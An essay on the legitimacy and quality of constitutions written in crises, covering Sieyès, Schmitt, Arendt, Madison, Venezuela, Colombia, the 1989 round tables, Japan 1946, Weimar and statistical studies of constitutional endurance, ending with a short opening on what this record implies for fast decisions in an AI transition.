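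France's twenty-five million people could not all meet, so Sieyès wanted them to elect special representatives to write a constitution. But someone first had to decide who would vote and whether the nobles would sit separately. The national will could not settle these questions, because the answers would determine who spoke for the nation. Sieyès replied that the third estate already was the nation, since by his count the nobles and clergy came to fewer than 200,000 people. Arato (2014) argues in *Time and Sequence in Changes of Constitutional Regimes* that any theory that makes "the people" the author of the constitution ends up substituting a part of them for the whole.

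Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, distinguished two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator suspends a constitution to save it, while a sovereign dictator removes it to make way for a new one and claims to act for a people that has not yet organised itself. Schmitt counted Germany's constituent assembly of 1919 as a sovereign dictatorship, because no other body could limit it while it governed and wrote the constitution.

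This fairly describes how much power a founding body can have. But Schmitt's only way to tell a founder from a usurper is to see who wins, so he explains why people obey founders but not why they should. Legal theory offers little more help. *The Importance of Constitution-Making* (Landau 2012) notes that Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist and one of Schmitt's main opponents, saw a revolution as a break with the entire legal order. After the break, there is no law by which to judge the new rulers until they make some.

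Scholars disagree about whether authoritarian leaders who invoke the constituent power are misusing the idea. Dixon and Landau think the theory can be misused for antidemocratic ends. Verdugo replies in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?* (2023) that these leaders don't need to misuse the theory, since its conventional version already permits what they do. He seems right about the conventional version, because it places no limits on the power, including any against abuse.

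### Promises made beforehand

Hannah Arendt rejected the third step, arguing in *On Revolution* (1963) that the American founders never started from nothing. The colonists had been making binding promises to one another since the Mayflower Compact of 1620, and they had towns, counties and elected assemblies with long experience of governing. These bodies survived the break with Britain and could send delegates to write constitutions. The French had no comparable bodies once the monarchy fell, so their revolutionaries had to appeal to a single national will, which changed from month to month.

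Arendt distinguished power, which people create by acting together and keeping their promises, from authority, which in America came from the founding itself. Later generations respected the founding and added to it, much as the Romans had done with theirs.

Arendt's account fits the states better than it fits the Federal Convention. The Articles of Confederation were themselves a mutual promise, which the Convention set aside. The earlier promises also left out enslaved people and Native Americans, whom the founders went on to govern or fight. Arato points out that her answer works only for a society already made up of small republics that want to federate. It is little help to a country whose local institutions belonged to the fallen regime.

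The political theorist Bonnie Honig doubts that founding is special. In *Emergency Politics* (2009), she argues that Rousseau's circle recurs every day, because children grow up and immigrants arrive under laws they had no part in making, and a democracy is always still forming the people who are supposed to govern it. If she is right, no founding could have solved the problem permanently, and a constitution with a doubtful origin is less unusual than it seems.

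The difference in degree is still large. When citizens of a working democracy dispute who has the right to decide, they usually have courts and elections to settle it for the time being, while founders often have neither. A bad answer also does more harm at a founding, because the people who gain power from it may write the rules for challenging it.

### Acceptance afterwards

Perhaps founders need no authority at the start if people later accept what they made. American officers drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946, and Japan kept it without amendment for more than seventy-five years. France accepted its 1958 constitution despite the coup threat that preceded it. Arato concedes that such constitutions can become legitimate however they began. He adds that even the American constitution's legitimacy was in serious doubt until the Bill of Rights.

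But acceptance in 1791 does not show that the framers had authority in 1787. Acceptance can give a constitution authority from then on, but a citizen deciding whether to obey in the first year can't know whether people will later accept it. People may also put up with a constitution because its rulers have made it dangerous to object, or because they see no alternative.

Arato warns founders against counting on the long run, "because the long run may never come". Egypt's constitution of December 2012 lasted about six months before the army suspended it. Japan and France are well-known successes whose constitutions survived, so someone who looked only at them would overestimate how often a new constitution comes to be accepted.

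### Madison's plea of necessity

The Federal Convention's critics said it had broken its instructions. James Madison offered several defences in *Federalist No. 40* in January 1788, and they don't all depend on one another.

Madison argued first from the delegates' instructions. Congress had asked them to revise the Articles of Confederation to make them adequate to the needs of the Union. If no revision could do that, the delegates had to give up either the Articles or an adequate government, and Madison thought the Articles mattered less. This is ordinary legal interpretation, but it works only if the Articles were beyond repair. Amendments letting Congress tax might have been enough, though single states had already blocked such amendments.

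Madison admitted one clear departure from the convention's instructions, the rule that nine states could bring the constitution into effect. He defended it by arguing that it would be absurd to let one small state decide the fate of the other twelve.

He also argued that the Convention had only proposed a constitution, and that the proposal was worth no more than the paper it was written on until the people approved it. A whole people can't spontaneously act together, so somebody has to begin without authorisation. This is his best argument, and it holds even without an emergency, since nobody needs special authority to make a suggestion. It answers the first step of the authority problem by distinguishing between proposing a constitution and imposing one.

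But the Convention also proposed the rule for approving its own plan. In *Federalist* No. 43 Madison asked by what right nine states could dissolve an agreement among thirteen. He appealed to "the absolute necessity of the case" and to self-preservation. He also suggested, more cautiously, that the states had broken the Articles so often that no state was still bound by them.

The nine-state rule was less aggressive than it looks, because it bound only the states that ratified. North Carolina stayed out until November 1789 and Rhode Island until May 1790. But the holdouts lost the union they had belonged to, and the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island shortly before the state gave in.

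Necessity is a dangerous justification mainly because the person who benefits from it usually decides whether it exists. In May 2000 Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld General Pervez Musharraf's coup of the previous October on grounds of necessity, but tried to use the same doctrine to limit him. It barred him from changing the constitution's fundamental features and gave him three years to hold elections. He held them in 2002, after decreeing amendments that let the president dissolve parliament. The judges had little independence to stop him, because he had removed those who refused to swear a new oath under his emergency order.

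To assess a claim of necessity, it helps to ask whether a lawful route was open, whether the founders departed from it further than they had to, and whether someone outside their control could refuse the result. The Convention does fairly well on the first and third questions, but its critics had the better case that it departed further than it had to.

### Bootstrapping

Elster uses "bootstrapping" to describe cases where an assembly expands its own authority beyond the mandate that created it. The term alludes to the impossible feat of lifting oneself off the ground by one's own bootstraps.

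The King of France had summoned the third estate as one of three separate orders, but on 17 June 1789 its deputies adopted a motion from Sieyès and named themselves the National Assembly. They also declared existing taxes illegal, because the nation had never consented to them, but authorised people to go on paying them for as long as the assembly continued to meet. If the King sent the deputies home, taxpayers would have an excuse to stop paying, and his government was already close to bankruptcy. The deputies had no better legal claim to speak for the nation than before, but the King could no longer ignore that claim without risking his tax revenue, and he gave way within ten days.

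Whether bootstrapping succeeds depends on how other people respond. Once enough officials, soldiers and taxpayers act as if an assembly has a certain authority, it has that power in practice, whether or not it has a right to it.

The Federal Convention expanded only its power to make proposals. It collected no taxes and dismissed no officials. Madison's argument that a proposal is only paper can therefore excuse the Convention, but not the French assembly, which expanded its power to give orders.

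### Venezuela, 1999

When Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in February 1999, his opponents controlled Congress. The 1961 constitution's procedure for general reform required the consent of Congress. Chávez instead called a referendum on whether to elect a constituent assembly. The Supreme Court had made this possible in January by reasoning that the people's sovereignty stood above the constitution's rules for changing it. About 38 percent of the electorate voted that April, according to Lawfare (2019).

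In August the new assembly, which Chávez's supporters dominated, claimed "original constituent power". It took over the judiciary, stripped Congress of most of its functions and asserted authority over local governments. In October the Court accepted that the assembly stood above the existing constitution. In December voters approved the new constitution, which lengthened the president's term and allowed him to run for immediate re-election. A week after the vote the assembly formally dissolved Congress.

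Landau (2013), in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong*, argues partly against Elster that constitutional designers in many crises should concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes, which are a new authoritarian regime or a breakdown of order. Elster and the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman favour special assemblies because they hope constitution-making can rise above ordinary politics, which Landau thinks is often unrealistic in a crisis. Such an assembly can make the worst outcomes more likely, because whoever controls it may use it to displace every institution that could restrain them. Bolivia came close to a breakdown in the years before its 2009 constitution, when the majority tried to impose a text on a resisting minority.

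Landau proposes constraining the strongest party, but whoever constrains it may be no safer. He suggested that Egypt's army might be helping democracy by holding back the Muslim Brotherhood, which had won the elections. In July 2013 the army removed the elected president, and a committee appointed by its government wrote the next constitution.

Colombia is the best comparison for Venezuela, because its Supreme Court had also endorsed an assembly with unlimited power.

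| | Colombia, 1990–91 | Venezuela, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful route to a new constitution | Blocked by earlier court rulings | Open, but needed the consent of Congress |
| Who set the electoral rules | The president and the main parties together | The president |
| Largest group in the assembly | Liberals, with just over a third of the elected seats | Chávez's supporters, with more than 90 percent |
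| What happened to Congress | The assembly ended its term early, after a deal between the parties | The assembly stripped it of power, then dissolved it |

Colombia had a much better claim of necessity than Chávez, who had a legal route to a new constitution and avoided it. Landau (2018) explains in *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America* that Colombia's old Court had ruled that only Congress could amend the constitution, and that not even an amendment could create another method. There was therefore no legal way to act on the broad agreement that the country needed a new constitution.

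No group could act alone in Colombia's assembly. When the assembly cut short the term of Congress, its members also agreed not to stand in the next congressional election, so they could not take the seats they had emptied. Popular enthusiasm doesn't explain the difference from Venezuela, because only about a quarter of Colombia's electorate voted for the members of the assembly, a lower turnout than in Venezuela's referendum.

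The contrast supports Braver's objection in *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective* (2018). Braver accepts Landau and Partlett's diagnosis but thinks they go too far in giving up on constituent assemblies. The contrast also complicates Verdugo's dilemma for those who want to rescue the idea of constituent power by adding democratic conditions. Verdugo argues that these conditions are unlikely to hold in a crisis, and that if they do hold, such a radical power is unnecessary. Colombia met reasonable conditions and still needed to break a rule. Such cases are probably rare, since they require both wide agreement and a legal system that provides no lawful way to act on it.

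Chávez's theory also became law in the 1999 constitution. Article 347 places the "original constituent power" in the people, who may call a new constituent assembly, and Article 348 lets the president initiate one. President Nicolás Maduro initiated one in 2017 without a referendum, after the opposition had won the legislature. That assembly passed laws in the legislature's place for more than three years and never produced a constitution.

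*The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions*, Partlett's study of constitution-making in twenty-one post-communist states, finds the same danger in a wider set of countries. Presidents in several of them, including Belarus and Kazakhstan, used referendums or special bodies to bypass parliament and concentrate power. The more successful countries mostly drafted their constitutions in inherited legislatures, after competitive elections had brought in new members. Some of this difference may reflect where the countries started, because a president can more easily bypass a parliament that is already weak.

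### The round tables of 1989–90

If unlimited authority is the danger, founders might do better to claim less authority. Arato calls this approach "post-sovereign" constitution-making, in which no one may claim to embody the people at any stage. Representatives of the old regime and the opposition first negotiate temporary rules, often in an interim constitution. Voters then elect an assembly, which writes the permanent constitution within those rules while a court oversees the process.

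He developed the model from Spain in the 1970s, South Africa in the 1990s and the round tables where communist governments in central Europe negotiated with their opponents. In Poland the talks ran from 6 February to 5 April 1989. The Communists and their allies kept 65 percent of the seats in the lower house and agreed to free elections for the rest and for a new Senate. That June, candidates backed by the trade union Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to them and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. In Hungary, talks that summer produced amendments that turned a one-party state into a parliamentary democracy with a constitutional court.

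In Poland and Hungary, the roundtable talks were negotiations with governments that still had something to concede, while in East Germany and Czechoslovakia they mainly organised a handover by governments that were already collapsing (Elster 1996, *The roundtable talks and the breakdown of communism*).

In Arato's model, founders' authority comes from several partial sources. Dictatorships usually have constitutions on paper, with rules for amending them, and negotiators can use those rules in earnest for the first time. Hungary's Communist-era parliament passed the round table's amendments in October 1989, so the change was legal even though the parliament was undemocratic. A country can't fairly elect the people who will write its first fair electoral law, because that election would already need a fair law. But it can let many groups negotiate the law in public before any of them knows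 how many votes it has. Arato compares this uncertainty to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Poland's Communists probably would not have offered a free Senate election if they had foreseen the result.

### Who elected the round table?

Nobody had elected the Polish opposition's negotiators. Lech Wałęsa and his advisers chose Solidarity's team, which excluded Poles who rejected any deal with the Communists. The negotiators settled some of the hardest questions at private meetings in a villa at Magdalenka, outside Warsaw. The lack of an election was also an issue in Bangladesh in 2026, when the Bangladesh Nationalist Party denied that an unelected government could bind an elected parliament.

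Arato replies that a round table admits it has no mandate and settles only what must be settled before an election. East Germany's round table declared at its first meeting, in December 1989, that it would not act as a parliament or a government. In Hungary, a public vote also checked the negotiators. Two opposition parties refused to sign the agreement and collected signatures for a referendum on delaying the choice of a president until after the parliamentary election. They won by about 6,000 votes in November 1989, and the presidential election did not go ahead.

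The reply works for the first stage, but modesty causes problems later. East Germany's round table wrote a draft constitution, and the parliament elected in March 1990 set it aside. Poland's lower house, with its reserved seats, was in a weak position to write a permanent constitution. Hungary never completed the second stage. In 2010 Fidesz won a little over half the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough under the existing rules to replace the constitution. It did so in 2011 without the other parties' support. The new preamble dates the return of national self-determination to 2 May 1990, when the first freely elected parliament met, and so leaves out the round table.

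Arato blames the Hungarians for not setting a deadline to finish their constitution, and one like South Africa's might have helped. Still, the 1989 settlement had governed the country for two decades before Fidesz replaced it. Fidesz could argue for replacing it because of its unelected origin, but was able to do so because it had a two-thirds majority.

The model also requires the two sides to be roughly equal in strength. Arato expects an old regime that feels secure to reform on its own terms, and revolutionaries to take power if they can. Both sides negotiate seriously only when neither can govern alone and neither knows how long the balance will last. He thinks revolutionaries can still follow the model's sequence by holding inclusive negotiations before the first election. Tunisia did this in 2011, when a broad commission agreed on a proportional electoral law. No party won a majority,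 and the assembly adopted a constitution with wide support in January 2014. In Egypt, the army imposed the interim rules and elections were held before inclusive negotiations, so the winners had little reason to compromise.

Tunisia was the best recent example of the model when Arato wrote. In July 2021 President Kais Saied, who had been elected with more than 70 percent of the vote, suspended parliament and said he was carrying out the people's will. A year later he put a new constitution to a referendum. The head of his own drafting committee disowned the text because Saied had rewritten it. About 30 percent of the electorate voted, and nearly all of them approved the constitution.

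## Whether crisis-born constitutions turn out worse

Tunisia's politicians followed much of the standard advice when they wrote their 2014 constitution, and it lasted eight years. American officers drafted Japan's 1946 constitution in about a week, and it has lasted nearly ten times as long. Two cases prove little, but they show why the last step of Elster's argument, from a flawed process to a flawed constitution, needs separate evidence.

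Elster thinks haste and wishful thinking damaged the Weimar constitution and the French constitution of 1848. He also includes the American constitution. In his view, the unrest of the 1780s arose because speculators had bought war bonds cheaply and wanted taxpayers to redeem them at full value. The framers wrongly blamed too much democracy, and their fear left later generations with too many checks on the majority. If he is right, the world's oldest constitution in force is flawed, so survival can't be the only test of a constitution's quality.

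A constitution can also be judged by whether the country became more democratic, whether its people's rights were safe, and whether violence returned, and these tests often give different results. Norway's constitution of 1814 has lasted over two centuries, but it barred Jews from the country until 1851 and Jesuits until 1956. There were no Jews or Jesuits in Norway when the assembly met. Elster thinks its members were repeating European clichés, and he calls this a cold prejudice. A calm assembly could easily have written the same clause, so not every flaw in a crisis-born constitution comes from the crisis.

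A constitution's collapse does not prove that it was badly designed, either. Horowitz gives the example of Lebanon, where civil war broke out in the mid-1970s under power-sharing rules agreed in 1943. One of those rules did fail, because it fixed the ratio of Christians to Muslims at six to five, based on a 1932 census, and could not adjust as the Muslim share grew. But the electoral system had encouraged candidates to seek votes from other communities, and the Lebanese restored it in much the same form after the war. Horowitz recommends asking whether each device produced the behaviour it was meant to. This is a better test than survival, though it takes far more work.

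### How long constitutions last

Most statistical work uses survival because it is the easiest outcome to count. Of the 792 constitutional systems that Elkins and colleagues had identified by 2007, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Estimates of the typical lifespan vary:

| Version of the study | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Draft, 2006 | Mean of 14.9 years, median of 8 |
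| Working paper, 2007 | More than half end before their twentieth year |
| Abstract of the paper | Mean of 17 years |
| Book, 2009 | Half last more than 19 years |

The publisher's page for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) gives the lifespan of constitutions as nine years, while another summary gives nineteen. Nineteen fits the 2007 estimate better. Lifespans are hard to estimate partly because nearly a quarter of the constitutions had not ended. Leaving these out would omit many of the most durable, and counting only their years so far would understate their lifespans. The 2007 estimate comes from a survival model, which uses the fact that each of them has lasted at least that long.

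The averages also hide large differences between regions. Brian Christopher Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, found that the 95 constitutions he counted in Western Europe and North America lasted a mean of 43 years.

Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions last longer when they are adopted through an inclusive process, easy to amend, and specific. Their 2007 paper says that such features can add decades. They also find that wars and regime changes shorten a constitution's life, but this finding is about crises that strike an existing constitution, while Elster's claim is about crises at its birth. The two are easy to confuse because unstable countries have many crises of both kinds. For example, a constitution written hastily after one coup may fall to the next for reasons unrelated to the haste.

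The finding on amendment is partly a matter of definition, because a constitution changed through its own procedure counts as surviving, however large the change. Norway has made 316 amendments in 67 different years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). A country with stricter amendment rules might have replaced its constitution two or three times to make the same changes. Still, the distinction is a real one, because amendments usually change much less than replacements do. Across 92 features, a constitution's text after a year of amendments correlates at 0.98 with the text before, while a replacement correlates with its predecessor at only 0.53.

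The US constitution does badly on all three counts. The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton describe it as the work of a few men who ignored their mandate, short on detail and extremely hard to change. They consider Norway's the better model, but they wrote their paper for a programme that Norway's foreign ministry paid for.

In 2014 the four oldest constitutions in force were those of the United States, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium. The last three came out of the Napoleonic wars and the revolution of 1830, and Elster counts the American one as a crisis case too. So a constitution written in a crisis can last a very long time. But if most constitutions come from crises, most old ones will too, so the list cannot show whether constitutions written in calm times would have done better.

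### Participation, democracy and violence

Many organisations that advise on constitutions recommend involving the public. Ginsburg and colleagues report that, in democracies, constitutions made with a referendum or a popularly elected assembly tend to last longer. They also describe a survey of twelve cases by Kirsti Samuels for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. She found that more inclusive processes led to stronger protection of rights and more accountable government, but twelve cases are too few to separate the effect of the process from other differences among the countries.

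Two larger studies disagree about whose participation matters most. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi, 2015) examined 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. After a new constitution, democracy improved in 62 countries and stayed the same or declined in 70. Democracy did better where citizens had taken part, and participation during drafting mattered much more than a referendum at the end. *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (Gabriel Negretto and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer, 2021) used constitutions from 1900 to 2015 and argued that agreement among rival political elites matters more than direct popular involvement. It found that liberal democracy improved where several parties with different supporters had shared control of the drafting, mostly in the first years afterwards.

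Both findings could partly reflect a willingness to share power that existed before anyone began to write.

Uganda provides evidence about individual citizens, because its 1995 constitution followed years of public meetings and written submissions. The political scientist Devra Moehler found that people who had taken part were no more likely to support the constitution than people who had not. People's opinions depended more on whether they supported the ruling National Resistance Movement and on what local leaders told them. Support was higher in Uganda than in seven other African countries, but that comparison can't show whether participation was the reason. Moehler did find that participants were more attached to democratic principles and watched the government more closely, which may be a benefit even if it makes them harder to please.

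Thailand wrote its 1997 constitution with public participation, and also barred the drafters from office for a period to limit their self-interest. A military coup ended it in 2006 and few people defended it, so taking part in the writing apparently did not commit many Thais to protecting it.

On violence, the main figures come from Jennifer Widner of Princeton, who looked at the five years after ratification.

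| Main deliberative body | Violence fell | Stayed about the same | Rose (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularly elected | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Appointed by the executive | 24% | 36% | 40% |

The difference is large, but a country has to be fairly peaceful to elect an assembly, while a government in the middle of a war may have to appoint one. The subtitle of one of Widner's papers on the subject includes the phrase "many reasons for modesty".

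### Do legislators favour the legislature?

Elster expects a mixed assembly, one that also passes ordinary laws, to give the legislature a large role and few restraints. The assembly's members tend to think well of the institution they belong to, and many hope to stay in it. His examples are the French constitutions of 1848 and 1946 and the Polish one of 1921. He finds less of this bias in Philadelphia, in Norway in 1814 and in Bonn, where the assemblies only wrote a constitution.

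Ginsburg and colleagues tested the idea by scoring constitutions on 21 possible powers of a legislature. Scores range from 0 for a constitution that contains none of these powers to 1 for one that contains them all.

| Main author of the constitution | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly elected only to write it | 103 | 0.38 |
| Assembly elected to write it that then became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
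| Ordinary legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| Executive, with or without a referendum | 84 | 0.30 |
| Other | 20 | 0.20 |

Constitutions written by legislatures gave the legislature no more power than those written by special assemblies. Constitutions written by executives gave it significantly less. Both results held after adjusting for the year of adoption. Ginsburg and colleagues add that countries inclined towards strong legislatures would probably also let the legislature write the constitution. That should have made legislatures look more self-serving than they are, yet the results still showed no such difference between them and special assemblies.

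In a footnote, Elster questions how the study classified its cases. He points out that the data include 33 constitutions of the Dominican Republic, including four that the dictator Rafael Trujillo enacted. A dictator's obedient congress has little freedom to pursue its own interests, so counting it as an ordinary legislature could hide the bias Elster describes.

The objection is fair, but it would change the result much only if many cases were misclassified. Suppose 20 of the 178 constitutions in the third row really came from dictators and scored 0.20 on average. Without them, the average for ordinary legislatures would rise from 0.37 to 0.39, barely above the 0.38 for special assemblies. Repeating the test on democracies alone would answer Elster better than arguing over individual cases.

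The second row may support Elster better. It covers assemblies like his French examples, which were elected to write a constitution and also passed laws, and it has the highest score. But it contains only 26 cases, and the gap is small. A later version of the study merged this group with the ordinary legislatures, and the combined average of about 0.375 no longer shows even that gap. An average of 21 powers could also miss Elster's concern, which was the absence of three particular checks: a second chamber, an executive veto and judicial review.

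Weimar doesn't fit his argument well. Its assembly passed ordinary laws while it wrote the constitution, yet it created a president who could dissolve parliament. Negretto also found that the type of assembly made no difference in Latin America. Together, these suggest that legislators tend only weakly, if at all, to write constitutions in their own interest.

Another of Elster's reasons for keeping constitution-writing separate from ordinary lawmaking, which the data do not test, is that members have limited time. The delegates in Philadelphia worked on one task for a summer, while the French assembly of 1789 kept having to stop for ordinary legislation and, increasingly, the business of government.

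### Japan, 1946

Japan surrendered in August 1945. That autumn General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, told Japanese leaders they would have to revise the 1889 constitution, which made the Emperor sovereign. The cabinet gave the work to a committee led by Matsumoto Jōji, a minister and legal scholar. On 1 February 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi* printed a committee draft that left the Emperor's position almost unchanged.

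MacArthur had his own deadline because the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied countries with authority over constitutional reform in Japan, was due to first meet on 26 February. Some of its members wanted to try the Emperor as a war criminal, but MacArthur thought he needed the Emperor to keep the country calm. On 3 February he gave his staff three principles: the Emperor would remain but answer to the people, Japan would renounce war, and feudal privileges would end. About two dozen Americans then wrote a complete constitution in secret. Several were lawyers, but none was an expert on constitutions. Beate Sirota, who was 22 and had grown up in Tokyo, drafted the articles on women's rights.

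One of the lawyers, Milo Rowell, had already studied a draft by a private group of Japanese scholars and journalists. That draft made the people sovereign and left the Emperor a ceremonial role.

On 13 February MacArthur's aide Courtney Whitney handed the text to Matsumoto and the foreign minister, who had come to discuss Matsumoto's own draft. Whitney said that accepting it would help MacArthur protect the Emperor, and that otherwise MacArthur might put it before the public himself. The American record presents the remark about the Emperor as a warning about what other Allies wanted, but Matsumoto remembered it as a threat.

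The cabinet gave in on 22 February. In early March, Japanese and American officials went through the translation in a session of about thirty hours. The Americans had proposed a single-chamber parliament, but the Japanese won a second chamber. The government published the result on 6 March as its own work.

Japanese voters elected a new lower house in April, with women voting for the first time. Parliament debated the draft constitution all summer and made real changes, including a new right to a minimum standard of living. The lower house passed it in August by 421 votes to 8, and it took effect in May 1947. The Allies had agreed that Japan could review it after a year or two, but the government chose not to reopen it.

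By most standards, the process that produced Japan's postwar constitution was bad, since foreigners wrote the first draft in secret while their troops were in the country. Yet Japan has remained a democracy, has fought no war since, and has not amended the text. Ginsburg and colleagues call Japan an anomaly because it did so well with so little public involvement.

The case is weaker evidence against Elster than it looks. The Americans were working to an external deadline, and little suggests that they were angry, frightened or elated. If strong passion is what spoils drafters' judgement, foreigners working to a deadline may judge better than revolutionaries drafting for their own country. The Americans' work was also only the first stage. The whole process took eight months from start to final approval, close to the median of ten months that Ginsburg and colleagues found in a random sample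 of 148 constitutions.

The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955, made revising the constitution one of its founding aims, so the constitution's long life doesn't show that everyone was content with it. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then a referendum, and for decades the party could not get the votes. Governments reinterpreted the text instead. Article 9 says that Japan will never maintain armed forces, but Japan has had what it calls Self-Defense Forces since 1954. The text is also short, at about 5,000 words in English, so later politicians settled many questions by ordinary law.

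Occupation does not explain the result either. Elkins and colleagues examined 42 constitutions written during or soon after a foreign occupation. On average, these did not last as long as others, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for other factors.

### Weimar and the French constitution of 1791

Germans elected the Weimar assembly on 19 January 1919, a week after troops had crushed a Communist uprising in Berlin. The members adopted the constitution on 31 July by 262 votes to 75. The three parties that had done most to write it held about three-quarters of the seats. They lost their majority at the next election, in June 1920, and never regained it.

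The fault that Elster identifies did serious harm. It let the president threaten to dissolve any parliament that overruled his emergency decrees. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in July 1930 after it rejected his decree, almost two years before the next regular election was due. In the early election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. If the president had been unable to combine the powers of decree and dissolution, parliament's rejection would have stood, and the Nazis might have had to wait for those gains.

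But waiting might not have been enough. By July 1932, with about a third of German workers unemployed, the Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats. Better drafting could not have produced a stable majority for the republic in that parliament. The constitution had already survived an attempted coup in 1920 and the hyperinflation of 1923, so its failure in 1933 probably owed more to the Depression and the politicians around Hindenburg than to hasty drafting in 1919.

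West Germany also wrote its constitution after a lost war, and that one lasted. Its drafters had learned from Weimar. They were also luckier than their predecessors, with rapid economic growth and American support where the Weimar Republic had faced reparations. Under the best-known safeguard of 1949, parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. Members have tried to use it twice, in 1972 and 1982. Its existence may have prevented other crises, but two uses are little evidence that the republic survived because of it.

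The case for blaming the text is stronger for France's 1791 constitution. The King could delay laws for years but could not dissolve the legislature, and the legislature could not replace his ministers by a vote of no confidence. When he vetoed measures against émigrés and rebellious priests, neither side could lawfully break the deadlock. The constitution also barred the next two legislatures from proposing amendments. On 10 August 1792, while France was losing a war, a crowd stormed the palace and ended the monarchy. Still, the King had tried to flee the country before the constitution took effect, and a monarch who wanted it to fail could have brought down a better one too.

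The constitution of 1958, which French politicians accepted under the threat of a coup, let the president dissolve the lower house to break such a deadlock. France has amended it about two dozen times and still uses it, even though it fails most tests of how a constitution should begin.

### The missing comparison group

To find out whether crises make constitutions worse, one would compare crisis-born constitutions with similar ones from calm times. Ginsburg and colleagues report that only about half of new constitutions followed within three years of a war, a coup, an economic or domestic crisis, or a change of regime or territory. The comparison is still difficult because many of the others came from autocrats, including Communist governments such as China's in 1982, so they only show what autocrats do in calm times.

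Few democracies have written an entirely new constitution in calm times. Sweden, Switzerland and Finland did, and their constitutions have lasted, but these countries would probably have done well with almost any sensible text.

Comparing hurried with unhurried drafting among the crisis cases has a different problem. A severe crisis makes drafters hurry, and it also leaves behind the armed groups, debts and hatreds that can destroy a constitution later. Suppose that haste does no harm, and that of 100 constitutions, 50 come from severe crises, where 30 percent survive for twenty years, and 50 from mild ones, where 70 percent do. The hurried constitutions would still fail more often, because more of them would come from severe crises.

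| | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Written in a severe crisis | 40 | 10 |
| Written in a mild crisis | 10 | 40 |
| Survive twenty years | 19 of 50 (38%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

In this example, hurried constitutions appear to do much worse, although haste made no difference to any of them. The bias can also make haste look better than it is, if a severe crisis weakens the groups that would have blocked a good reform. And when a crisis is bad enough, as in Libya after 2011, drafters may never finish, so the worst cases are missing from any list of constitutions.

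Researchers could still compare degrees of pressure by recording, for each process, how many people had died in political violence in the previous year, how close the nearest troops were, and how long the drafters had before an outside deadline. The best comparison would be among equally violent cases whose deadlines came from something unrelated to the conflict, such as the date of an international meeting.

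Allison Stanger's study of the post-communist countries, which Horowitz summarises, found no correlation between writing a constitution quickly and achieving stable democracy. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia did not make a new constitution their first task, and practised democracy under amended versions of their old ones. Several successor states of Yugoslavia quickly adopted constitutions that favoured the largest ethnic group, which made minorities more willing to fight. All these countries came out of the same collapse, so the comparison is fairer than most. But a government that wants to shut out a minority has a reason to move fast, so its intentions may explain both the speed and the result.

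Comparing clauses within a single constitution would also help, because the country and the crisis are the same for all of them while the pressure often varies from week to week. If drafters settled some articles in committee over several months and others in the last few nights, a researcher could check which ones later politicians amended, ignored or fought over. The hardest questions usually come last, so the late clauses would cause more trouble even if nobody had rushed them. Matching clauses on the same subject across several countries would reduce that problem.

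### Removing distortions

In his later work, Elster stops trying to work backwards from a good constitution, arguing that nobody has an independent standard for what one would be. He turns instead to the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedure. When two children share a cake, having one cut and the other choose reliably gives the fair result. A jury trial is less reliable, but there is still a fact about whether the defendant committed the crime. In a fair lottery, there is no right answer apart from the procedure, so any result is fair.

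Constitution-making is a fourth case, which Elster calls "impure procedural justice". Unlike the first two, it has no known right answer, and its procedure can never be clean enough for the third, because some members will always care more about proving themselves right than about making a good constitution. The designer removes the distortions that rules can remove, uses judgement to make the unavoidable trade-offs, and accepts the result.

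Some of Elster's remedies concern information. A large assembly brings in more knowledge, but as Bentham pointed out, each member has less reason to study a question, since one vote in a thousand rarely matters. Elster proposes a paid staff to establish the facts, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule. Other remedies concern the way people argue. In the French assembly of 1789, most speakers read from prepared texts, addressed the galleries and the newspapers, and did not answer one another. Elster found no speaker there who publicly changed his mind, though he admits he might have missed one in some twenty thousand pages. Delegates in Philadelphia, who met behind closed doors, did change their minds. An assembly could ban written speeches, as Mirabeau proposed, or seat members at random, as a later French assembly did, so that they don't sit only with their allies.

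This is a sensible response to the lack of good outcome data. A convener can see that drafters should have accurate facts and should not fear for their lives, even without knowing what makes constitutions last. Most of these measures are also cheap, so they are worth trying even if they help only a little.

Elster acknowledges, however, that the evidence for them is thin. Research on biased judgement comes mainly from juries and other small groups, and the history of assemblies is "mostly anecdotal". He thinks it can suggest what might go wrong but cannot show a rule's net effect. He hopes only that it will make future conveners stop and think.

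Removing one distortion does not always improve a constitution if others remain. Norway's unrealistic enthusiasm in 1814, for example, probably led to a better constitution. Meeting in private at Versailles would have protected the deputies from the crowd, but Elster suspects they might then not have broken with the old order at all. A designer who looks only at the process cannot recognise such cases in advance.

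## What the record predicts for decisions in a fast AI transition

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI is likely to force decisions that last at least as long as a constitution, and to leave much less time to make them. They think AI that could replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

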